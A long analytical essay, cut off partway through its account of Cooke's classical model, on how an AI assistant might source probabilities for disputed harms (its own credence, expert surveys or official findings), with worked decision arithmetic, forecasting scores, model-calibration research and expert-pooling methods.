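# Where an AI assistant should get its probabilities for contested harms

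## Credence-weighted harm and the probability it needs

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude get many requests where helping could contribute to harm. Often everyone agrees that the harm exists. An overdose of sleeping pills is dangerous, for example, and when a user asks about doses, the open question is whether that user will take one. Other requests involve a contested harm, meaning a harm whose existence or causal mechanism informed people dispute. For example, a start-up might ask an assistant to write the notification schedule for a social app aimed at teenagers. Researchers disagree about whether heavy use of such apps makes teenagers depressed, so even complete information about the start-up and its plans would not settle whether there is a harm to weigh.

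One way to handle a contested harm is to weight it by the probability that it is real. The assistant can get that probability from three obvious sources. It can use its own judgement, formed from its training data and whatever it looks up. It can use an expert survey, which gives either the share of experts who agree or a set of probabilities that someone must combine into one. Or it can start from an official position (a finding, classification or recommendation that a public body issues under its mandate) and translate that into a probability.

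### The formula and its break-even point

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Credence-weighted harm is the size of a harm if it is real, multiplied by the credence that it is real. For a single request the assistant should count only the part of the harm that its help adds, which gives:

credence-weighted harm = p × H × s

Here p is the credence that the disputed mechanism is real, H is the average size of the harm if it is, and s is the share of that harm that would not happen without the assistant's help. This average already accounts for the possibility that most teenagers on this app would be fine even if social apps do cause depression. The value of s is small if any marketing employee could write the same schedule in an afternoon.

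People can argue about H and s too, but disagreement about p is what makes a harm contested, so it helps to hold the other two fixed, which requires stating the claim carefully. "Social apps cause depression" is true even if they cause only a tiny amount of it, so a sceptic might give it 0.8. If that tiny effect amounts to 5 units of harm, the credence-weighted harm is 4. Someone with a credence of 0.35 in an effect worth 50 units gets 17.5, and so is more worried than the sceptic despite having a lower credence. Probabilities from two sources are comparable only if they refer to the same claim, with roughly the same size of effect.

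Suppose the help brings a benefit of 10 units. It adds 50 units of harm if the mechanism is real (say, a tenth of a total of 500) and none if it isn't. If p is the credence that the mechanism is real, helping is worth it when 10 is more than p × 50, so the break-even credence is 10/50, or 0.2.

Suppose the three sources give probabilities of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.60, in no particular order. The expected harms are then 5, 17.5 and 30. Helping produces a net gain of 5 at 0.10, but a net loss of 7.5 at 0.35 and 20 at 0.60. The request and the stakes are the same in each case, so whether the assistant helps depends on which source's probability it uses.

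The choice of source doesn't always matter this much. With a benefit of 10, declining is better under all three probabilities if the harm is above 100 units, because even a probability of 0.10 then gives an expected harm greater than the benefit. If the harm is below about 16.7, helping is better under all three. Between those values, the decision depends on the source. If the harm added by helping is smaller than the benefit, helping is better at any credence, and the assistant can ignore the dispute. Real assistants also have intermediate options, such as adding a warning or proposing a milder version. Each has its own benefit and harm, and therefore its own break-even point, so there are more places where the source could change the outcome.

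There is a further reason to care about p in particular. When an assistant misjudges individual users, it is too trusting with some and too suspicious with others, and over many conversations the mistakes partly cancel. A disputed mechanism is either real or not, for everyone at once. If it is real and the assistant works with 0.10, it helps every time and loses 40 units every time. If it isn't real and the assistant works with 0.60, it declines every time and forgoes 10. Over 10,000 requests those errors come to 400,000 and 100,000 units. (Whether such lopsided costs should also change how much evidence one demands before accepting a claim is the problem of inductive risk.)

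### What makes a probability good

If three sources give different probabilities, the natural question is which source tends to be right. Forecasting research divides a source's accuracy into two properties.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70% prove true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that prove true than to claims that prove false. A forecaster can be calibrated but lack discrimination. The Brier score, which reflects both, is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with outcomes coded 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better.

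Suppose 30 of 100 claims about possible harms turn out to be true. Anna knows only this overall rate, so she gives every claim a probability of 0.3. She is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the claims come true, but her probabilities don't help distinguish the true claims from the false ones. Her Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

Ben gives 0.6 to 40 of the claims, and 24 of those prove true. He gives 0.1 to the other 60, and 6 of those prove true. He is as well calibrated as Anna, but he also separates the likelier claims from the less likely ones, and his score is 0.15. Carla sorts the claims as Ben does but gives 1 to his 40 and 0 to his 60. She is wrong on 22 claims and scores 0.22, slightly worse than Anna.

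Now attach a request to each claim, with a benefit of 10 for helping, and let an assistant follow each forecaster's numbers:

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Brier score | Net result if each real harm is 50 | Net result if each real harm is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.3 for all 100 claims | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.6 for 40 claims, 0.1 for 60 | 0.15 | +300 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 for Ben's 40, 0 for his 60 | 0.22 | +300 | −600 |

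At a harm of 50, the break-even credence is 0.2. Anna gives every request 0.3, so the assistant declines all 100 and achieves nothing, even though she is perfectly calibrated. With Ben's numbers, it helps with 60 requests, for a benefit of 600 and a harm of 300. Carla's numbers lead to the same choices as Ben's, so her bad Brier score doesn't affect the outcome.

At a harm of 200, the break-even falls to 0.05. The assistant now declines if it uses Ben's 0.1 but still goes ahead if it uses Carla's 0, and the six harms she dismissed total 1,200 units against a benefit of 600. So a source needs discrimination to be useful at all, and its calibration matters most when the break-even is close to its estimates. For severe harms, calibration matters most at the low end of the scale, where the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 can change the decision.

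All of this assumes that somebody eventually finds out which claims were true. Forecasters call a question resolvable if its answer will become known and can be used to score a forecast. Many claims about contested harms can't be resolved, at least not within the period when the assistant has to act. Even when one can, a single score is not enough to judge a source. A source that gave a claim a probability of 0.35 scores 0.42 if the claim proves true and 0.12 if it proves false, but it takes scores on many claims to tell whether the source is good or was just lucky or unlucky.

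### What developers tell their models

The two developers have published long documents on how their models should behave. Both developers ask for something like good probabilities, but their guidance on harm, evidence and uncertainty doesn't spell out where a probability for a contested harm should come from.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its general-access models, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority on both. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company released it on 21 January 2026 and uses it directly in training, including to rank responses.

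Anthropic's guidance on costs and benefits lists eight considerations that affect how much weight a potential harm should get, and several fit the formula above. Severity and breadth belong to H. Counterfactual impact, illustrated by a request for freely available information, is s. The first consideration, "the probability that the action leads to harm at all", looks like p, but its example, "a plausible set of reasons behind a request", concerns what the user probably wants, which is the uncertainty in the sleeping-pill case. A doubtful mechanism also fits under this heading, since an action can't lead to a harm that doesn't exist, but the example doesn't help with it.

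Anthropic also warns Claude against treating an unhelpful response as automatically safe. The arithmetic should therefore count the benefit of 10 as a loss when the assistant declines. A policy of assuming the worst about every contested harm would lose such benefits.

Anthropic comes closest to naming a source for these probabilities in the part on honesty, where it asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Together, these requests rule out simply copying probabilities from an agency or a survey, and they seem to make the model's own credence the default.

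An agency's finding is evidence, and so is a survey in which most specialists agree, but the passage sets no weight for either. It also gives no test for what counts as a good reason to disagree. A model could therefore follow the instruction exactly and move either nearly all the way to the official view or hardly at all.

The instruction's scope is also unclear. Anthropic states that its honesty principles cover only Claude's own assertions, and that its harm-avoidance principles govern whether Claude should help with a task. On a strict reading, the calibration passage applies to what Claude tells a user about teenage depression but not to whether it writes the notification schedule, which falls under the list of eight considerations. I think few readers would want a model to state one credence and act on another, and Anthropic describes honesty as partly a practice of tracking the truth,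 but extending the calibration passage to decisions about whether to help is an inference. Anthropic can also issue more specific guidelines on topics such as medical advice, and these often contain knowledge that Claude lacks by default. One of these could specify where Claude should get its probability for a particular harm.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The wording below comes from the 27 October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later revisions, on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. The August revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both revisions also included small edits that OpenAI did not list, so the current text may differ in places.

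For factual questions, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to rely on "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". For a contested harm, these two measures can differ. A survey of specialists measures acceptance, but the assistant would have to judge evidential support itself. If 70% of specialists accept a mechanism because of studies that the assistant finds weak, the two measures support giving that mechanism different amounts of attention. The passage also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, or whether a public body is a reliable source when other public bodies disagree with it.

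OpenAI ranks outcomes under uncertainty from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score, where lower is better, produces the same order. If the claim is true, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 score 0.01, 0.09, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81. The ranking is therefore a rough scoring rule and, like any other, can be applied only when someone knows which answer was right.

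Unless a user or developer asks for percentages, the assistant should also express its doubt in ordinary language. That probably makes its answers easier to read, but "I think" can mean a probability of 0.35 or 0.60, and the user can't tell which one the assistant used, or whether it used one at all.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) shows a deeper difference from Anthropic's approach. OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society. It puts serious harms under hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and otherwise lets people direct the model. In one of its examples, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should simply write it, even though the harm from tobacco is not contested. So for a contested harm outside the hard rules, p would seem to affect mainly what the assistant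 tells the user, and much less whether it helps. OpenAI still needs its own p when it decides which harms deserve a hard rule.

In the same post, OpenAI describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override. It also lists "calibrated expression of uncertainty" among behaviours that may need their own training techniques. Calibrated expression only requires the model's words to match its credence, so the credence itself can still be poor.

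### Grounds for choosing a source

These documents leave the choice of source open, and four considerations bear on it. The most direct is track record, which covers how well calibrated and discriminating each source has been on questions that have resolved, and how much we can infer from that about questions that haven't. Bias is systematic error in one direction, which more data from the same source won't remove. Manipulability is how easily an interested party, such as a company that sells the disputed product, could change the source's probability. Legitimacy is whether the people affected by the assistant's decisions have reason to accept the source's authority over them, including whether the developer has the right to choose the source on their behalf.

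## The case for the model's own credence

A model can read every survey and official report on a contested harm and still act on its own credence, just as a doctor can read the national guidelines and still decide for herself how to treat a patient. People who favour this source need to believe that the model's number is the best one available once it has taken the specialists into account, but they don't have to believe that the model knows more than the specialists.

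### The total-evidence argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A rational agent decides on the basis of all the evidence it has.
2. Surveys and official findings are evidence, and a model can read them along with the studies behind them.
3. So the credence that the model reaches after reading everything should guide what it does.

The need to use all the evidence is clearest when part of it is misleading. *Deference for Bayesians*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of published papers suggesting that covid lockdowns had no effect. Countries with worse outbreaks tended to have stricter lockdowns, so comparing countries could easily miss a real benefit. Anyone who knows how the virus spreads has strong reason to expect fewer infections when people stay out of crowded pubs. A decision based only on the papers would leave that knowledge out.

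Statisticians have a standard method for using expert opinion as evidence. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a review of such methods, recommends treating an expert's opinion as data, weighted by how credible the decision-maker considers the expert. Suppose a model's credence in the teenage-depression mechanism is 0.35, and it is then told that an agency has classified the mechanism as a probable harm. Bayes' rule raises the credence to about 0.62 if the agency issues such findings three times as often for real harms as for unreal ones, but only to about 0.39 if it issues them 1.2 times as often.

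With a break-even credence of 0.5, that difference would decide whether the assistant helps. So the model needs to understand the agency accurately, and *Learning from Experts* warns that there is often little empirical evidence about how well an expert predicts. But if the model has that understanding, surveys and official positions become inputs to its credence rather than alternatives to it, and using only one of them would mean ignoring the rest of the evidence.

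### Specificity, speed and honesty

A model can adjust its probability to the age group, dose or time of day in a request, while a survey has fixed wording and an official finding has a fixed scope. Specialists might give a probability of 0.4 to the claim that social media harms adolescents, but a start-up might want to send two notifications a night to 13-year-olds. An agency's finding about a drug might cover standard doses in healthy adults when the user wants to know about a quarter of the dose.

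The model can also adjust its estimate quickly. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a trial in which a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch estimated the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system cited 212 sources and answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A panel of experts would take much longer. But a model that doesn't search has no information published after its training data, so its estimate can be more out of date than a recent survey.

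The argument from honesty doesn't depend on the model being accurate. Suppose an assistant tells the start-up that it gives the harm a 0.35 probability, but declines its request because it has translated an official position into a probability of 0.60. The start-up would reasonably think the refusal was based on the 0.35. If Claude stated its own credences, as Anthropic asks, but acted on official numbers, it would often create this kind of false impression.

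The assistant could avoid the deception, though, by telling the start-up that its own estimate is 0.35 and that it uses the agency's figure for requests of this kind. Officials often apply rules they would have written differently, and they aren't lying as long as they don't pretend to agree. So honesty gives the assistant a reason to reveal which number it used, but doesn't require it to use its own.

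### When to defer to someone else's number

Philosophers have worked out fairly precise conditions for adopting another person's credence. Ned Hall introduced a useful distinction between an expert who has more information and one who reasons better from given information. His *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004) concerned how objective chances should constrain rational credences.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, used a weather forecaster to separate the two. If she has all my information and more, and reasons well from it, a person in my position should simply adopt her probability. In symbols, where P is the listener's probability function and P′ is the forecaster's:

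P(rain | she has P′) = P′(rain)

If she has plenty of data but is drunk, her information is good and her judgement isn't, so the formula no longer applies. It also fails if she is sober but doesn't know that the listener has been seeding the clouds. Her 5% for rain is then too low, and the listener should adopt what she would think if she knew:

P(rain | she has P′) = P′(rain | X)

Here X is the listener's extra information. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats in this second way a guru.

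The guru formula weakens the argument from specificity. The model knows the details of the request and the agency doesn't, but that alone is no reason for the model to use its own judgement about the harm. It could instead estimate what the agency's scientists would conclude if someone told them about the 13-year-olds and the late notifications. The model's own view of the harm is the better choice only if its judgement is at least as good as theirs.

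Full deference is rarely appropriate. If the forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, Elga would conclude that she was crazy. Full deference also has a technical problem when advisers are unsure of themselves, as most sensible advisers are. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes an adviser who always gives a credence of 0.8 to whichever of two hypotheses is false. If she found out what her own credences were, she could work out which hypothesis was true. So under a rule like the guru formula, someone can count as deferring to her while knowing that she is wrong.

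Dorst and colleagues proposed that you should defer to an adviser if, whatever the decision, you would rather make it with her probabilities than with your own. They proved that this is equivalent to always expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. The test can also cover a single question, such as tomorrow's weather, since few advisers are good on every topic.

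It can therefore be rational to act on a probability you don't share. In an example from a LessWrong post on *local trust*, an adviser called Alice is known to be overconfident when she says 75%. Someone who must choose, before hearing her credence, whether to let Alice decide can still do better by letting her, whatever the stakes.

Suppose an agency assesses 80 claims of harm, each bearing on a different request, and gives 20 of them each of the probabilities 0.10, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.90. In those groups, 1, 6, 14 and 19 claims prove true, so the agency is overconfident at 0.25 and 0.75. A model that can't tell the claims apart gives them all 0.5. If helping with a request brings a benefit of 10 and each real harm does 35 in damage, the break-even credence is about 0.29. The model's 0.5 is above that, so it declines every request, for a net of 0. If it used the agency's probabilities, it would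 help with the 40 requests rated 0.10 or 0.25, for a benefit of 400, a harm of 245 and a net gain of 155.

A supporter of total evidence can fairly point out that a model using the true frequencies would do slightly better still, with a gain of 165, because it would decline the 20 claims at 0.25. But those extra 10 units require a good record of the agency's past errors, which the model doesn't need for the first 155 as long as the agency is better than the model.

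### Which kind of expert is a model?

A model is an expert relative to a typical user or developer in the sense that it has more information. It has read more about adolescent depression than almost any of them, and it can look up the rest. It is less clear whether the model is better informed than a panel of specialists, who may have seen unpublished data and know which laboratories do careful work.

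The model's judgement is harder to vouch for, even in weighing what experts say, which is the task the total-evidence argument gives it. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested how models react when a source endorses one possible answer to a question. The higher the source's stated expertise, the more the models followed it. When a high-expertise source endorsed a wrong answer, the models switched to it more often and became more confident in the error. Models trained to reason at length before answering were about as susceptible as the others.

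The gradient is sensible in itself, because experts deserve more weight. The problem is that the models grew more confident in wrong answers they could have caught by checking. A model like this might read an agency's report and the studies that undermine it, and still settle close to the agency's number because of the agency's name. Its "own" credence would then add little but noise to the official position.

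Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discussed the reverse situation, where people must decide whether to defer to a machine. One option is to let the authority's verdict replace your own reasons. The usual argument for this is that if the authority has a reliably better track record than you, mixing in your own evidence risks making the result worse. Lange rejected replacement for AI, partly because people can't see how a system reached its verdict or easily notice when it fails. He would have users defer to a proven system by default, but hold back when the question falls outside the system's validated domain, the system shows bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

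Lange thinks few current systems would qualify as proven in this sense, since they would need sustained accuracy in the domain and continuing checks on it. Contested harms make this standard harder to meet, because comparably reliable authorities usually disagree about them. Developers and users therefore have weak grounds for treating a model's probability as final. The same conditions apply when a model reads an agency's report and the agency is the authority. Under them, the model may depart from the official position if it has a specific reason.

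### Getting a number out of a model

A developer can get the model's credence in several ways, and these can give different answers.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask it for a percentage. Another is to ask whether the claim is true, then divide the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the next word by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". A third is to run the model many times and either average its percentages or count how often it gives the same answer. Finally, a research pipeline such as FutureSearch's has one or more models search, read and argue before producing a forecast.

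*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three on 1,614 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. The table shows calibration error, where 0 is perfect, for two open models from Meta and Alibaba.

| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One stated percentage | 0.119 | 0.111 |
| Average of ten stated percentages | 0.099 | 0.097 |
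| Probability of "Yes" | 0.265 | 0.230 |

The probability of "Yes" performed so badly because the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Once the reasoning favored one answer, that answer got nearly all the probability, so the probability of "Yes" was often close to 0 or 1. A developer who used this method would get far more extreme credences than one who asked the same model for a percentage.

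The answer a model is most likely to write can also differ from the one it rates most likely to be correct when checking. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had a small model, Qwen3-8B, produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. Its most likely answer matched its highest-rated answer on only 592 of them.

The ratings can also be incoherent. A model that knows nothing about a person might, when asked about each year separately, give a 60% chance that he was born in 1980 and a 60% chance that he was born in 1990. In the trivia experiment, the model's confidences in competing answers often added up to more than 100%, and the total was higher on average for questions it got wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin think this happens because a model that knows little about a topic treats the mere mention of a claim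 as evidence for it.

Their remedy is to ask about the alternatives too and divide each probability by the total. Suppose a model, asked about each outcome separately, gives a probability of 0.30 to social apps causing a large rise in depression, 0.60 to a small rise and 0.70 to no rise. These add up to 1.6, so the corrected probability of a large rise is 0.30/1.6, or about 0.19. If only a large rise would do enough harm to matter and the break-even credence is 0.2, the assistant should decline if it uses the raw probability but help if it uses the corrected one.

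The correction reduced the calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 0.547 to 0.164 on a set of hard factual questions, and averaging the result with the agreement between repeated samples reduced it to 0.089. Discrimination also improved. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may be more coherent to begin with. The method also assumes that a model inflates all the competing claims by about the same factor. That may not hold for a contested harm, where one hypothesis can be much more familiar from the news than the others.

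Another repair is Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to old forecasts and their outcomes, then uses it to adjust new forecasts. If events that a model rated at 0.8 happened 65% of the time, the curve pulls 0.8 towards 0.65. Dai and colleagues found that this reduced the calibration error of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.104 to 0.034 but left discrimination unchanged. A rising curve keeps the claims in the same order, so it can't correct a bad ranking.

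The curve may also fail on new kinds of question. When Dai and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-32B's forecasts on questions from another platform, Kalshi, the calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.148. They also trained a second, small language model on outcomes and human forecasts. This model reads the question as well as the first forecast, and it reduced the error on Kalshi to 0.059. But it needs thousands of resolved questions, and it gets part of its skill from human forecasters, so the resulting probability is no longer purely the first model's own.

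For research pipelines, the evidence on agreement is mostly anecdotal. On the question about colds, a system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, FutureSearch gave 7%, and a human superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave 5–10%. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only one question, and nobody will know the answer until 2040. At $8 a question, a developer would probably run the pipeline once per disputed mechanism and reuse the result, which would lose some of the specificity that made the model attractive.

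The argument from honesty is harder to apply when different methods of getting a model's probability give different answers. If a model states 0.35, its probability of answering "Yes" is 0.05 and the recalibrated figure is 0.25, it isn't obvious which is its own credence. The developer has to choose a method, and should choose the one that scores best.

### Does the argument apply to imperfect reasoners?

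A perfect reasoner gives an agency's report exactly the weight it deserves, so its credence after reading the report is, in expectation, at least as accurate as the agency's finding. An imperfect reasoner can misjudge that weight and end up with a credence less accurate than the finding. The total-evidence argument shows that the model should act on the credence its evidence supports, which may differ from the credence it actually has.

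Suppose an agency classifies 100 claims as true or false and gets 90 right. A model reads all the agency's reports and disagrees on 20 claims. If the model is right on 8 of these and the agency on the other 12, the model gets 86 right overall. Even though it had all of the agency's evidence and more, it would have got 90 right by copying the agency's answers.

Copying the agency isn't the best policy either. Suppose that in 6 of the 20 disagreements the model had read a study published after the agency's report, and that it was right in 5 of those. If it departs from the agency only in those 6 cases, it gets 94 right. This is an example of Lange's condition about new evidence. The extra evidence is valuable, but to benefit from it the model has to identify which of its disagreements are worth acting on.

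Defenders of the model's own credence can reasonably reply that telling a model to defer to an agency doesn't solve the problem of poor judgement. Someone still has to decide whether the agency is reliable, whether its finding covers the app in question, and which agency to follow when two conflict. If the model makes these decisions, poor judgement may lead it to defer to the wrong agency.

I don't think the reply can be fully answered, but a judgement about a source is often easier to check than one about a harm. The agency may have a record on other questions, while the dispute about teenage depression may stay open for decades. A developer can also choose the source in advance and test that choice, rather than leave it to the model in each conversation.

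The model does have to rate the source independently of the dispute. According to Elga, when you disagree with someone, your credence that you are right should equal the credence you would have given, before thinking the issue through, to being right in such a disagreement. If two friends judge a long series of horse races without learning the results, and one takes herself to be 70% likely to be right each time they disagree, she will eventually conclude that she is the better judge without having checked a single race. A model that sided with itself against an agency in every dispute would likewise become confident that it was the better judge, with no evidence that it was more accurate.

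It is reasonable to trust your own answer over someone else's when theirs is absurd. If two people split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can be fairly sure the second made the mistake. Contested harms are seldom so clear, and it is hard to judge someone's reliability independently when you also disagree with them about related questions. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann doesn't regard Beth as equally reliable on abortion, because she thinks Beth is wrong about the related questions. A model could discount specialists on teenage depression in the same way, because it disagrees with them about screen time, sleep and how to read correlational studies. The discount would then rest on the model's own untested judgement, and only a test on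 questions with known answers could show whether it was justified.

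## The case for aggregated expert surveys

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a model's untested judgement can ask specialists instead. For the teenage-depression claim, the developer would write to a few hundred researchers, ask each how likely the claim is, and combine the answers into a single probability for the assistant to use.

Specialists have read the studies closely, and many of them know which data sets are poor and which results failed to replicate. Any one of them can still be badly wrong, but when many answer separately, their errors partly cancel. Suppose each specialist's probability is typically off by 0.20 from the one the evidence supports. If their errors are independent, the average of 25 answers is typically off by 0.20/√25, or 0.04. In practice, specialists share textbooks, methods and favourite studies, so their errors tend to go the same way, and averaging doesn't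 remove the errors they share. If the correlation between any two specialists' errors is 0.3, the average of 25 answers is typically off by about 0.11, and asking a thousand specialists reduces that by less than 0.01.

Outsiders can also check a survey. The team that runs it can publish whom it invited, the exact questions and every anonymised answer. A critic who suspects that industry money swayed the result can recompute it without the funded respondents. A model's estimate of 0.35 is much harder to check this way, because nobody can easily remove one group of authors from its training data.

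The term "expert survey" covers methods that produce quite different results. In an agreement poll, specialists say whether a claim is true, and the result is the share who say yes. In a probability survey, each specialist estimates how likely the claim is. In structured expert elicitation, a small panel follows a formal procedure, often with rounds of feedback or with answers weighted by each expert's past performance.

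### Why agreement is not probability

The share of specialists who agree in a poll that a harm is real can be far from their mean credence, so it isn't a reliable value for the probability p. Suppose 90% of specialists have a credence of 0.6 that the harm is real and the other 10% have a credence of 0.4. If those above 0.5 answer yes and the rest answer no, 90% agree, but the mean credence is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

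The share of specialists who agree can even rank two claims in the wrong order. If 60% of specialists hold a credence of 0.95 in a second claim and 40% hold 0.45, only 60% agree with that claim, but its mean credence is 0.75.

Treating the share of specialists who answer yes as a probability matters most when the harm is severe. If every specialist has a credence of 0.3, nobody answers yes. An assistant that took this as a probability of 0 would help with a request whose break-even credence is 0.2, even though every specialist's estimate implies that helping does more harm than good. To turn a share into a probability, the developer has to make assumptions about how sure the respondents were and how sure they thought they had to be before answering yes. A survey that asks for probabilities avoids both assumptions.

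### Combining the answers

Suppose five specialists give the claim probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. There are three common ways to pool them.

The linear pool is a weighted average, where the weights w add up to 1:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights it is the ordinary mean. The median is the middle answer. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability to odds, o = p/(1 − p), then takes

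o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and converts the result back with p = o/(1 + o). Here the odds are about 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 1.5 and 9. Their product is about 0.0197, whose fifth root is 0.456, which gives a probability of 0.31.

| Rule | Pooled probability | If the lowest answer is 0.0001 instead of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.31 | 0.12 |

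At a break-even credence of 0.25, the assistant helps under the median and declines under the other two rules. In the last column, one extremely confident sceptic changes the decision under the geometric mean. A single answer of 0 would make the pooled probability 0 under that rule, whatever the other four specialists thought.

The linear pool is guaranteed to score at least as well as its specialists do on average, which is valuable when a question may never resolve. If the claim is true, the five specialists' Brier scores average 0.50 and the pool scores 0.40. If it is false, they average 0.24 and the pool scores 0.14. Either way, the pool beats a randomly chosen specialist by 0.11 on average, because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error. A developer can rely on this without knowing who is right, though the best specialist may still do much better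 than the pool.

The correct rule for combining experts' probabilities depends on how their answers came about. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when several rules are correct and checked the results in simulations. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and you don't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* opens with such a case, in which one expert gives a claim 10%, another gives it 1%, and you have no idea which to trust. The average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. The geometric mean is exact when, for example, both experts exaggerate or understate in ways that cancel when their log-odds are averaged, or when their evidence comes from two equal samples whose results should be averaged.

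### Extremizing

The linear pool always lies between the lowest and highest answers, so it can be too cautious when each specialist knows something different. Suppose two researchers start at 0.5, run separate studies, and both end at 0.7. Each study supports the claim of harm by odds of 7 to 3. Someone who has seen both studies should multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or about 0.84, but the average is still 0.7.

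Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled probability away from 0.5. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* describes one method, which raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1. In the two-study case, d = 2 gives exactly 0.84. For the five specialists, d = 1.5 would move the geometric mean from 0.31 to 0.24, and d = 2 to 0.17.

The justification depends on how much evidence the specialists share. If the two researchers had read the same study, 0.7 would already be right. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concluded that forecasts from a team that works closely together need little extremizing, while those from widely different sources need a lot. In the models of *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), the more information forecasters share, the less extremizing is needed, and the more often the pooled forecast should be made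 less extreme instead. Specialists in a contested harm mostly argue about the same published studies, so their pooled forecast probably needs only a small correction, if any.

A second reason to extremize applies even when all the experts have the same evidence. An expert who should say 0.95 can err upwards by at most 0.05 but downwards by much more, so random errors pull the average towards 0.5. According to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, the median doesn't have this problem, and arguably neither does an average of log-odds. The correction is therefore mainly for the linear pool.

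Pushing away from 0.5 can also go in the wrong direction. Suppose past experience suggests that only 20% of claims like this one prove true, and two researchers with separate studies each raise their credence from 0.2 to 0.4. Both found evidence for the harm, so the combined probability should be above 0.4. For independent evidence and a shared starting probability π, Tammet and colleagues give the formula

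combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

which here yields odds of 1.78, or a probability of 0.64. Extremizing 0.4 with d = 2 would instead lower it to 0.31. The push has to be away from the starting probability, which is often well below 0.5 for speculative harms.

An analyst can choose d by trying many values on old forecasts whose outcomes are known and keeping the best. But *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that this adds a free parameter, and the best value for old geopolitical questions may not suit new ones. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that for one kind of average, a small push outwards is more likely to help than to hurt. For a contested harm, the developer could publish the pool at d = 1 and show whether any plausible d would change the decision.

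### Delphi and Cooke's classical model

Pooling combines experts' answers as given, whereas structured elicitation is meant to improve the answers first or to give more weight to the more reliable experts.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s. A facilitator sends the panel a questionnaire, and each member replies privately with an estimate and the reasons for it. The facilitator then circulates the anonymous reasons and a summary of the estimates, typically the median and the spread. Members read these and may revise their estimates. After two or three rounds, or when the answers stop changing, the facilitator reports the final median and the remaining spread.

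In the five-person panel, the member at 0.90 might cite an experiment that the member at 0.05 had never seen. Because the arguments are anonymous, a junior researcher's good argument has a better chance against a famous professor's bad one. But members can also drift towards the median simply because it is the median, so a narrower spread in the last round isn't by itself a sign of accuracy.

Cooke's classical model, which Roger Cooke described in 1991, doesn't require the experts to agree. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain that the experts and the facilitator instead commit in advance to a method for combining the estimates. The method has six steps:

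1. The analyst writes seed questions, whose answers she knows, or will soon learn, and the experts don't. The best ones concern the same subject as the real question, such as figures in an official report due next month. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.
2. For every question, each expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the scale into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
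3. The analyst counts how often the true seed answers fell in each band. If N is the number of seeds, s the observed share in a band and p the expected share, she computes T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), summing over the bands. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, which the analyst reads off a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.
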